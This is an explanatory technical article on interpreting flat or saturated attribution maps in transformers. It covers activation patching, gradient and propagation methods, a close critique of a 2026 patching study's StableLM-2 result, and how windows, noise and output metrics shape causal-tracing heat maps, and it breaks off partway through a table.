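# Flat and Saturated Attribution Scores in Transformers: What Equal Values Across Tokens and Layers Mean

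## What attribution scores measure and when they count as flat

An attribution score measures how much one token, activation or component of a neural network contributed to a chosen output. Researchers compute these scores for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to find out which words of a prompt and which parts of the network a prediction depends on. They often plot the scores as a heat map, with tokens along one axis and layers along the other. They usually hope that a few cells will stand out, but in a flat map all the values are nearly equal, whether at zero, at full effect or somewhere in between. A flat map can be an accurate picture of the network, but it can also result from the choice of measurement or a weakness of the scoring method.

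The definitions below all use the same example. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023) use this pair in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* to explain how experimenters trace a fact through a network.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that the first prompt splits into "The", "Eiffel", "Tower", "is" and "in", and that "Colosseum" takes up two tokens, so that both prompts have five. The network looks up a vector for each token and passes the five vectors through a stack of layers. At each position there is one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language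 Models*, $x_i^l$ is that vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and a layer makes two additions to it:

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The second addition comes from a feed-forward block, which treats each position separately. The first comes from attention, the only step that moves information between positions. Attention consists of several heads working side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one:

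$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head sums the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another learned matrix and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. Because $j$ never exceeds $i$, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "in" can therefore contain information about the Eiffel Tower, but the words after "The" cannot affect the vector there.

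Modern models also normalise the vector before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction. Because of this normalisation, the influence of what a layer adds depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a logit, or unnormalised score, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so experimenters often track a difference between logits, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) favour this measure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* because, apart from the effect of normalisation,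 each component's addition to the residual stream shifts the logit difference by a certain amount.

### Scores from interventions

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another, rerunning the rest of the network and measuring the change in output. It takes three runs. In the clean run the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter stores its activations. In the corrupted run the model processes "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the corrupted one with a single activation overwritten by its stored clean value. If $m$ is the logit difference, the effect on a common scale is the recovery:

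$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and patching the vector at "Tower" in some middle layer brings it to +2. The recovery is then 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, applies the same ratio to the logit of the correct token alone and interprets negative values as interference, meaning that the patch pushes the output away from the clean one. The formula also allows values above 1.

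To make a map, the experimenter repeats the third run for every layer and position. Five tokens and twelve layers require sixty patched runs, one for each cell. Each cell measures how much inserting one clean vector into an otherwise corrupted run restores "Paris". It does not show where the network worked out the answer, because the vector at a given layer already contains everything that earlier layers added at that position. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* therefore treats such a map as a record of where the information that distinguishes the two prompts is located at each layer.

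Part of the map is known before the experiment. "The" comes before the first word that differs, so its vectors are identical in both runs and its cells are zero at every layer. At the input, only the two landmark tokens can have any effect, and after the last layer only "in" can, because the network computes the logits from that position. The zeros at "The" are correct, but they don't show that the model could do without the word, because patching measures only the effects of what differs between the two prompts.

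Experimenters also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution this way, as the size of the average change in the output measure when the component's clean activation is replaced with the corrupted one. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient for the answer, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two heads each carry the landmark's identity to "in", and either one is enough. Restoring one brings back "Paris", but corrupting one changes little because the other still delivers the information. This redundancy can give the same head a high score in one direction and a score near zero in the other. If the answer depends on both heads, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting one removes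 the correct answer.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) argue in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that a single cell generalises less than circuit diagrams tend to imply. If component A feeds component B, their outputs can be summarised by the numbers $a$ and $b$. Patching A lets the network recompute B, which in the simplest case moves the pair along a line $b = ma + c$. Patching B leaves A at its clean value, which keeps the pair on the line $a = a_0$. An interaction of the form $(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$ is zero on both lines, so patching one site at a time cannot detect it, however large it becomes when both sites change. If two cells each have a recovery of 0.5, patching both will therefore not necessarily yield 1.

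### Scores from gradients and from propagation

Sixty runs take little compute, but a map over every neuron of a large model can take billions of runs. Gradient methods avoid this by calculating how fast the output would change under a tiny change in each activation. A single backward pass computes this for all activations at once. The simplest score of this kind for an input token is gradient times input, $\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$, the dot product of the token's vector with the gradient of the output $f$. It is a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the vector shrank to zero.

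Attribution patching, despite the similar name, is a gradient-based estimate of activation patching. For an activation $A$ it approximates the effect of the patch as

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial A}\right|_{A = A_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Computing every cell of the map takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The method assumes that the output changes linearly as the activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one. Nanda considers this assumption reasonable for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but poor for a whole residual-stream vector, where the patch is a large change and normalisation makes the response nonlinear.

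The assumption fails most clearly when a function is saturated, meaning that small changes in its input barely affect its output but a large change would alter it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore zero, so a gradient score assigns $x$ no importance, even though the output would drop to 0 if $x$ were 0. The attention softmax in a transformer can produce the same effect.

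Propagation methods are the remaining family. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the logit of "Paris" and passes it backwards, using fixed rules to divide each component's share among its inputs. Attention rollout uses only the attention weights. It adjusts the weight matrices for the residual stream, multiplies them together across successive layers, and treats the product as a table of how much each input token contributed to each later vector. Neither method replaces an activation and reruns the model.

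*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) warns against reading the scores of most attribution methods as causal effects. It argues that gradient scores in particular describe associations relative to a chosen reference, and are causal only under further assumptions that researchers rarely state.

### Completeness

Many methods measure contributions against a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a row of zero vectors. Completeness is the property that the scores $a_i$ sum to the difference between the output at the input $x$ and the output at the baseline $x'$:

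$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfies this equation exactly. Plain gradients and recoveries from patching do not. For example, the recovery for "in" may be close to 1 in each of the last four layers, but the sum of those values has no meaning. Relevance propagation is designed to satisfy a layer-by-layer version of the equation, called conservation, in which the total relevance is the same at every layer.

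Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, not how it is divided among the tokens. If the logit of "Paris" is 8 higher for the prompt than for the baseline, the scores satisfy completeness whether each of the five tokens gets 1.6 or "Tower" gets 8 and the rest get 0.

### Four patterns that look flat

The most familiar flat scores are those near zero. They may cover a single token, as with "The", or the whole map. In some models, the architecture prevents patches from having any effect across large regions. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes one such region in the language model Gemma-4-E4B-it, whose last 18 of 42 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers. From layer 23 onward, later computation no longer reads the vectors at non-final positions, so patching them always scores zero.

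Cells near full effect can also result from the design of an experiment. If a patch replaces the residual stream at all five positions of the example at once, the rest of the computation is identical to the clean run, so recovery is 1 whichever layer is patched. Recovery is also 1 at every layer if the two prompts differ only in their last token and the patch replaces the vector at that position, because all earlier positions already match. In a standard transformer, a row of ones from such an experiment gives no information about which layer is responsible for the behavior.

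The scores in a map may also all equal some intermediate value, such as 1.6 for each of five tokens or a recovery of 0.5 in every cell. The 0.5 recovery may be misleading. Nanda points out that when the clean and corrupted logit differences are equal and opposite, such as +4 and −4, a patch that merely breaks the model's output, making all logits equal, brings the difference to zero. The recovery is then 0.5, even though the patch restored no information about Paris.

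The last pattern appears only when the scores are added up. The invented scores below divide a logit of 8 for "Paris" among the five tokens at three depths.

| Layer | The | Eiffel | Tower | is | in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

A plot of the totals is a level line, but the cells show relevance moving from the landmark to the final token. When the method conserves relevance, its rules make the totals equal, so equal totals don't show that all layers matter equally. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes conservation as contributions that sum to the prediction logit in each layer.

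### Three explanations, often combined

Equal scores may reflect the model's causal structure. If an output depends on its inputs only through their sum, and the inputs have the same value and the same baseline, they should get the same score, and a method that produced a peak would be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues make equal scores in such cases a requirement, which they call symmetry preservation.

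The output measure, the normalisation, the averaging over prompts and the colour scale can also flatten an attribution map. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, describe an extreme case involving the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Using it to score how much each token affects the whole prediction gives every token in every prompt a first-order score of zero. This is because the divergence between the original prediction and a perturbed one is at its minimum, zero, when the perturbation is zero, so its gradient there is also zero.

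Scores may also be equal because the method cannot detect a difference, as with the gradient of a saturated function. A method can also give equal scores where another gives unequal ones. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, the smaller value, which determines the result. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, assigns half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that a score has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, such as the reference input, the path and the rule for dividing credit.

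One map can contain all three. Suppose an experimenter scores the Eiffel Tower example by attribution patching, with the probability of "Paris" as the output measure, and finds low values everywhere. The cells at "The" are zero because nothing later in the prompt can affect them. The cells at "Tower" may be low because a saturated softmax makes the gradient too small to reflect their effect. Values across the whole map may also be low because the corrupted run gives "Paris" a probability close to zero, where even a large change in the logit barely changes the probability.

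These cases are hard to tell apart from the finished map. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method or from the side effects of altered inputs. An experimenter can, however, change one part of the method at a time. Switching from probability to logit difference would raise the scores in the faint cells if the choice of measure had made them low. Using real patches instead of the gradient estimate would raise the scores at "Tower" if the estimate was the cause. The cells at "The" would stay at zero through both changes.

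## Full recovery at every layer in a patching experiment on StableLM-2

In 2026 Marín patched the residual stream of three language models one layer at a time. Mean recovery was about 1 at every layer in StableLM-2 1.6B, about 0 at every layer in LLaMA-2 13B, and slightly above 0 in Mistral 7B. Marín attributes the StableLM-2 result to a coding error and excludes it. That diagnosis needs checking, because some patching experiments give exactly 1 at every layer even when the code is correct.

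### The experiment and its results

Marín wrote 300 queries, 100 each on financial compliance, medical protocols and transport regulation. In 182 of them, which the paper calls deep-constraint queries, a surface cue favours the wrong answer and the model has to apply a rule to reach the right one. In 66 control queries the cue and the rule agree, and in 52 neutral queries no such rule matters. The model processes every query once with a correct continuation appended and once with an incorrect one. The paper describes each continuation as a single token, so the pair for the earlier example would be "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome".

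For each query and layer, Marín replaced the residual-stream input to that layer in the incorrect run with the state from the correct run, then computed recovery from the correct token's logit. These are the means and standard deviations across queries:

| Model | Middle layers | Late layers | Control queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.01 ± 0.97 | −0.05 ± 0.95 | −0.03 ± 1.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 ± 0.97 | 0.16 ± 0.96 | 0.07 ± 1.00 |
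| StableLM-2 1.6B | 1.13 ± 0.80 | 1.01 ± 0.89 | 1.38 ± 0.74 |

Mistral's mean was 0.32 on deep-constraint queries and −0.06 on neutral ones. Marín considered this difference too small and too variable to point to any particular layer.

The means are still informative despite the large spread. If each query counts once, a standard deviation of 0.95 over 300 queries gives a standard error of about 0.05, so LLaMA-2's late-layer mean is consistent with 0 and very far from 1. StableLM-2's mean of 1.38 on 66 control queries is about four standard errors above 1. Individual queries in both models landed far from the mean, so neither mean describes a typical query.

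An earlier version of the paper called StableLM-2 "uniformly hyper-sensitive" and reported all three models together as a null finding. A later version keeps the StableLM-2 numbers in the table but marks them as an artefact.

### The misaligned-index explanation

Marín gives two reasons for rejecting the StableLM-2 numbers. A patch at the first layer cannot supply the later computation that produces the answer, and normalised recovery cannot legitimately exceed 1. The paper suggests that the patching code used the wrong stored states. Such code has to match a list of stored states to the layers that receive them. Marín validated this matching for models whose layers are in a container called `model.layers`, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral. According to the paper, StableLM-2 uses a container called `transformer.h`, where the index pointed to the wrong stored state. The patch would then have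 inserted information from a nearly finished computation at every layer.

The published code for the architecture does not fit that account. In *modeling stablelm*, the file that defines StableLM in Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers are in `model.layers`. The developer jon-tow switched StableLM-2 1.6B to the same class for version 4.38 of the library in *merge*, an update to the model's public repository, and Marín's implementation notes concern version 4.40 and later. Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp*, a paper on a tool that gives different architectures a common interface, that the name `transformer.h` belongs to GPT-2. Unless Marín loaded an unusual version of the model, the difference between containers cannot be the cause.

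Another kind of indexing error remains possible. In the StableLM code, entry $i$ of the stored states is the input to layer $i$, and one further entry holds the output after the final normalisation. The code would insert nearly finished information everywhere only if it picked the same late entry each time, for instance because a fallback branch always took the last item in the list. An off-by-one error would instead insert a state from the next layer, which is far from finished early in the network.

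### When full recovery is guaranteed

Suppose the two prompts differ only in their last token, as with "Paris" and "Rome" above. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run as one in which the model computes its states in the usual order but uses the inserted value wherever there is a patch.

Let $x_i^{\ell,+}$ be the vector that enters layer $\ell$ at position $i$ in the correct run, $x_i^{\ell,-}$ its counterpart in the incorrect run, and $n$ the last position. All positions before $n$ start from the same embeddings in both runs and never read from position $n$. Their vectors therefore match at every layer:

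$$x_i^{\ell,+} = x_i^{\ell,-} \quad \text{for all } i < n$$

Patching position $n$ replaces the only vector that differs, so the input to layer $\ell$ becomes the complete input from the correct run:

$$(x_1^{\ell,-}, \dots, x_{n-1}^{\ell,-}, x_n^{\ell,+}) = (x_1^{\ell,+}, \dots, x_{n-1}^{\ell,+}, x_n^{\ell,+})$$

The rest of the network is a fixed function of these vectors, so it must produce the same output as in the correct run. Therefore, $m_{\text{patched}} = m_{\text{clean}}$ and recovery is 1 for every $\ell$.

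Marín's first reason for rejecting the StableLM-2 numbers therefore fails in this design. After a patch at the first layer, the later layers still run on the patched input, so the patch does not have to supply their computation. Patching at that layer amounts to replacing the word "Rome" with "Paris". A network with random weights would give the same result, so the result gives no evidence of where a trained model processes facts.

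Patching every position has the same effect no matter where the prompts differ, as long as they have the same number of tokens. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which studies how a model chooses between rewards at different times, calls all-position patching uninformative for this reason and patches only the last token before the model's choice. The prompts in that study also differ at earlier tokens, in their time horizons and reward amounts, so recovery at the last token can vary from layer to layer.

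The guarantee holds only when the whole vector is patched, so it does not cover patches to a single head or to one direction in the residual stream. It also requires later layers to read only the current residual stream. Gemma-4-E4B-it does not meet this condition because its later layers reuse keys and values from earlier ones. After a late patch, the last position in that model could still attend to its own key and value from before the patch, and recovery could fall short of 1. The two unpatched runs must also give different outputs, or the recovery formula divides by zero.

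Where the guarantee applies, it applies to each query separately, so the mean should be 1 and the standard deviation 0, apart from rounding errors. StableLM-2's late-layer mean of 1.01 fits, but its standard deviation of 0.89 does not, and neither does the 1.38 on control queries. LLaMA-2 and Mistral miss the required value altogether. If the experiment matched its description and the patch covered the response token, Marín threw out a result that was closer to correct than the ones that remained.

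### Which tokens differed in Marín's runs

Marín does not state which positions the patch covered, but says the paper's other measurements use the state at the response token, so that position is the most likely target. If the code patched only an earlier position, both runs would have the same vector there, and recovery would be exactly 0 for every query. That would explain LLaMA-2's mean but not its standard deviation of almost 1.

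The paper also contains evidence that the two runs ended in the same token. In one example, the correct answer begins with "Acetaminophen" and then explains that aspirin interacts with warfarin, while the incorrect answer recommends aspirin as the standard treatment. Both answers are whole sentences ending in a full stop. If the code appended these full answers, the prompts differed at many earlier positions but had the same last token.

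A measurement at the embedding layer supports this reading. Marín subtracts the state of the query-only run from the state of each of the two answer runs and compares the directions of the resulting vectors. Their mean cosine similarity at this layer is 1.00, which is what identical final tokens would produce. If the final tokens differed, the two vectors would normally point in different directions, with a cosine of about 0.5 for unrelated embeddings of equal length.

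If the runs did end in the same token, patching the last position would no longer guarantee full recovery at every layer. At the first layer, the patch would replace a full stop with an identical full stop, so recovery would be 0. It would then rise as attention brought in information from the differing words, reaching 1 after the last layer. StableLM-2's recovery of about 1 in the earliest layers would therefore suggest an error, as Marín concluded, and a plausible cause would be an index that always selected a late state. Marín's argument about the first layer holds for the sentences in the appendix but not for the single-token design in the methods section.

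The LLaMA-2 result is hard to explain under either design. Patching the last position should give high recovery in the late layers, even when the differing words come earlier, because little computation remains, but the late-layer mean was −0.05. A patch that failed to run would give 0 for every query. The scores varied, so something changed the output, in different directions on different queries. The example answers differ in length, so if the code copied states by absolute position, it could have replaced one word's vector with an unrelated word's.

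A small gap between the unpatched runs could also produce this pattern. The recovery formula divides by that gap, so small errors in the patched output can produce large positive or negative values. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes a small gap in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. With one test sample, patching the final token gave 100% recovery, and none of the other 264 positions did. With 64 samples, the gap was so small that no layer produced a valid recovery value. Marín mentions a rule for clipping values, which may mean that extreme ratios occurred. However, a perfect patch would still give full recovery with a small gap, since the numerator and denominator would be equal.

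Marín limits the causal conclusion to LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and leaves open whether the processing is spread over many layers or happens in one place that the method missed. A third possibility, also consistent with the numbers, is that the patches were faulty in those models too.

### The flat profile of Qwen2

Marín left Qwen2 1.5B out of the patching, but it produced a flat profile in a different measurement. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the network's output matrix to see which tokens it already favours. Marín applied it at every layer and compared the logits of the correct and incorrect tokens, $z^+$ and $z^-$:

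$$\kappa = \frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+} + e^{z^-}}$$

A value of 0.5 means no preference. In the incorrect runs of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, the mean fell as low as 0.08, or about 11.5 to 1 in favour of the wrong token. In Qwen2, the mean was 0.50 in both runs at every depth.

In an earlier version of the paper, which covered four models, Marín took this as evidence that Qwen2 lacked the mechanism and suggested a size threshold between 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters. The later version adds Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model whose mean in the incorrect runs falls to 0.25, which makes such a threshold unlikely. Marín now thinks the flat profile is probably a tokenizer artefact. Qwen2's tokenizer splits some response words into several pieces, so the code may have read the state before the end of the answer.

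The splitting would produce 0.50 if the code represented each answer by one of its pieces and both answers shared that piece. $z^+$ and $z^-$ would then be the same number, and $\kappa$ would be exactly 0.5 whatever the network computed. Marín's ratio between the lengths of the correct and incorrect vectors also looks wrong. It is 0.998 ± 0.025 at all four depths in the table, although it varies with depth in every other model. Four identical values are more likely to be one measurement repeated than four measurements that happen to agree.

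### Prompts that differ at an earlier token

To avoid guaranteed full recovery, researchers can use prompts that differ earlier, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The design then guarantees only that recovery starts at the landmark tokens and finishes at "in". The layers at which it moves between them depend on the model, and the sweep is run to find them.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, found a clear transition of this kind in Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses among answer options. Each option has a name and a description, and Laya reads its score from a marker token placed in front of them. The researchers moved each name onto another option's description, then patched states from the original input into the swapped one. Laya chose the correct description on 90.3% of the original inputs and 26.6% of the swapped ones. Recovery on the two sets of questions that they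 used to select components was:

| Patched tokens | Layer 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names, markers and descriptions | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The names row is almost flat up to layer 15, and this plateau is real. Because layers only add to the residual stream, information can stay at one position for many layers. Patching the names works equally well at layers 8 and 15 because most of the relevant information has not yet reached the markers. The markers row has a second plateau after layer 16, when most of that information has arrived. Only the change between the two plateaus points to a particular layer.

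The bottom row has almost no transition because it shows the result of patching the source and destination together. Its values are slightly below 1 in the earlier layers, probably because the patch is incomplete. The researchers could patch a name only if its replacement had the same number of tokens, as 86% did. Laya's attention also runs in both directions, so changing a name can affect the vectors at any position, including unpatched ones.

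Khan and colleagues confirmed the transition with a separate intervention. When they blocked attention from each marker to its own name in layers 14 to 17, the share of swapped questions on which Laya followed the name fell from 66.9% to 16.2%. They had predicted in writing that the model would read the names in the first third of its layers, so the patching result differed from what they expected.

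Other sweeps from 2026 show similar movement. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers and changed only the first. They found that a single head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from corrupted words. At the first layer of a ten-layer model, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching a clean one. In later layers, clean positions had the larger effect, even when the analysis left out the final position. Attention added a roughly equal amount at the clean positions in each layer, while the accumulated state there had a growing effect. Scores for each layer's own contribution can therefore stay flat while scores for the residual stream rise.

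### Recoveries above 1

Recovery can exceed 1, contrary to Marín's second reason for rejecting the StableLM-2 result. Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. Restoring head A's clean output in the corrupted run raises the difference by 10, restoring head B's lowers it by 2, and the effects add. The recovery is 10/8, or 1.25, for head A and −0.25 for head B. Patching both gives exactly 1. Head A's recovery exceeds 1 because the patch restores its contribution without head B's opposing one, which is also present in the clean run.

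*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found opposing contributions of this kind when it patched GPT-2 small on sentences that mention two people and repeat one name, where the model has to produce the other name. Heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 had the largest positive recoveries, while head 7 in layer 10 had a strongly negative one. Recovery was also strongly negative at the position of the repeated name in the early layers. If the recoveries add up to 1, any negative one means that the positive ones sum to more than 1, although no single one has to exceed 1.

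A complete patch of the only position that differs also restores every opposing contribution. Recovery should therefore be 1, and a value of 1.38 is as wrong as 0.62 would be.

### Checks on patching code

The simplest check is self-patching, which copies a run's own states back into it and should leave the output unchanged. Khan and colleagues found a difference of 0.0. Their modified version of the model also matched the standard one to within 0.00006 on 48 items. Self-patching can detect a wrong layer index, because a state from another layer would normally change the output, but it can't detect a patch that never runs, because the output would still be unchanged.

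Copying all positions from a different prompt of equal length covers that gap. Recovery should be 1 at every layer and for every query, which is a good test of the code even though it can't help locate a computation. Patching a position before the first difference between the prompts should give a recovery of 0. The last stored state needs separate handling because in the StableLM code it has already passed through the final normalisation, and inserting it before that step would normalise it twice.

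Software updates can break a patch that used to work. Dumas reports that version 4.54 of the transformers library caused silent errors in many experiments by making Qwen and Llama layers return activations directly instead of in a tuple. When the *nnterp* tool loads a model, it tests the shapes of layer outputs and whether interventions affect the model's output. It caught the change on the first day. Dumas describes these tests as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness. Marín's LLaMA-2 patches would probably have passed the intervention test, since they clearly changed something. Marín also found that collecting hidden states while patching the same layers could produce invalid numbers without an error message.

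None of these tests shows whether two positions correspond in meaning. Printing the token at each patched position in both runs would reveal a split word in Qwen2 or a shared full stop in the longer answers. When prompts differ in length, researchers need an explicit rule for matching positions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* aligns the headings that its prompts share and interpolates between them.

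Marín has released corrected code that captures and inserts states at the same point in each layer, but has left the StableLM-2 rerun to later work. Self-patching with the original code would test the diagnosis directly and would take 24 runs per query, one for each layer. If that code was inserting a late state at every layer, self-patching should change the output at nearly all of them.

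## Heat maps flattened by the output metric, normalisation and averaging

A heat map can come out flat even when the patching code works correctly. The experimenter has to choose how to corrupt the prompt, how many layers to restore at once, which output metric to use, and how to scale and average the results. Any of these choices can make unequal effects look equal, and some can produce a peak that would not appear with another choice. Most of them come up in causal tracing, the version of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a language model recalls facts.

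### Causal tracing of factual recall

The main experiment used 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. One of the paper's examples is "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". For the corrupted run, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and repeated this ten times per prompt. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then restored clean activations in the corrupted run and measured how many percentage points of that probability each restoration recovered.

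Restoring the layer 15 residual-stream vector at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. The reported average gap between the clean and corrupted runs was 18.6 points, so this is about 0.47 of the gap.

They found, however, that restoring what a single feed-forward or attention block adds to the stream had "generally negligible effects", so a map with one block per cell would have been nearly flat. They took this as a sign that the decisive information builds up over several layers, and restored ten adjacent blocks at a time instead. The effect of restoring feed-forward blocks then had a clear peak of 6.6 points at the last subject token, compared with 1.6 points for attention.

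The noise also had to be strong enough. When its standard deviation only matched that of the embeddings, the corrupted run stayed so close to the clean one that the effects of individual states were hard to see. The map is faint in this case because the corruption did little damage, which left little for any patch to restore.

### How a window spreads one layer's effect

Let $e_k$ be the effect of restoring the block in layer $k$ alone, and suppose for the moment that effects add. Meng and colleagues' window runs from four layers below the plotted layer $l$ to five above it, so the plotted value is

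$$W(l) = \sum_{k=l-4}^{l+5} e_k$$

If only layer 17 matters, with an effect of 0.3, then $W(l)$ is 0.3 at every layer from 12 to 21 and zero elsewhere. One active layer has produced ten equal cells. More generally, neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, and the difference between them depends only on the layer that enters and the layer that leaves:

$$W(l+1) - W(l) = e_{l+6} - e_{l-4}$$

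Two adjacent cells are therefore equal whenever those two outer layers have the same effect, whatever happens in the nine between them.

A windowed map can also make an evenly spread effect look concentrated. Suppose that the same total effect comes from ten layers, 13 to 22, which contribute 0.03 each. The map then rises steadily to 0.3 at layer 17 and falls away, forming a pointed peak instead of the plateau produced by a single layer. Windows are also cut short at the ends of the network. The window at the first layer covers six blocks and the one at the last layer covers five, so a model in which every block contributed equally would appear to have weaker layers at both ends.

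Patching a window of layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda compared the two using the original noise and probability measure. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peaks in the windowed maps were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those in the summed maps. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that the layers may jointly perform a step that none of them can perform alone.

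When Zhang and Nanda patched one feed-forward block at a time, they found a weak peak or none in the middle layers, whichever corruption and output measure they used. The nearly flat map and the peaked, windowed map each accurately reflect the intervention that produced them, because no single block restores much, while several together restore more than expected from their separate effects. However, the windowed map cannot support a claim about the layer at the centre of the window. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects seem small. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values from bar charts, patches single layers as well as windows of two or four. The small windows limit the blurring across layers, and readers can compare the results with those for single layers.

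### Noise and token replacement

Zhang and Nanda also repeated the factual-recall experiment with 145 pairs of prompts matched for length, like the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair. With five-layer windows, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16. Replacing the subject with another subject made that peak hard to see, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

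They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur with ordinary text. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". In clean runs, a group of heads at the final position gives "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", the heads showed the same pattern with the names' roles swapped. When they added noise to that token instead, the heads put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, so the near-equal weights were a product of the noise.

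Restoring the heads that normally guide this choice also led to less recovery after noise (0.49) than after token replacement (1.04).

Token replacement sometimes gives a sharper map than noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, its peaks were up to four times as strong as those from noise. When GPT-2 small had to complete a date range with a later year, noise gave scattered results, while replacement picked out several heads that earlier research had identified. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where suitable prompts exist. The two methods also remove different information. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum leaves the model with a famous landmark in a European capital, so the patch only has to restore which landmark it is. Strong noise can hide that the subject is a landmark, and some of the extra effect under noise may come from restoring that broader information.

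### Probability and logit difference

The choice of output measure can flatten a map even if nothing else changes. Suppose that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only two possible answers. The probability of "Paris" then depends on the logit difference $d$ through

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Three patches bring the logit difference to 3, 5 and 8. If the clean run has a logit difference of +8 and the corrupted run has −8, the scores are:

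| Patch | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | Recovery by logit difference | Recovery by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.953 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| B | 5 | 0.993 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
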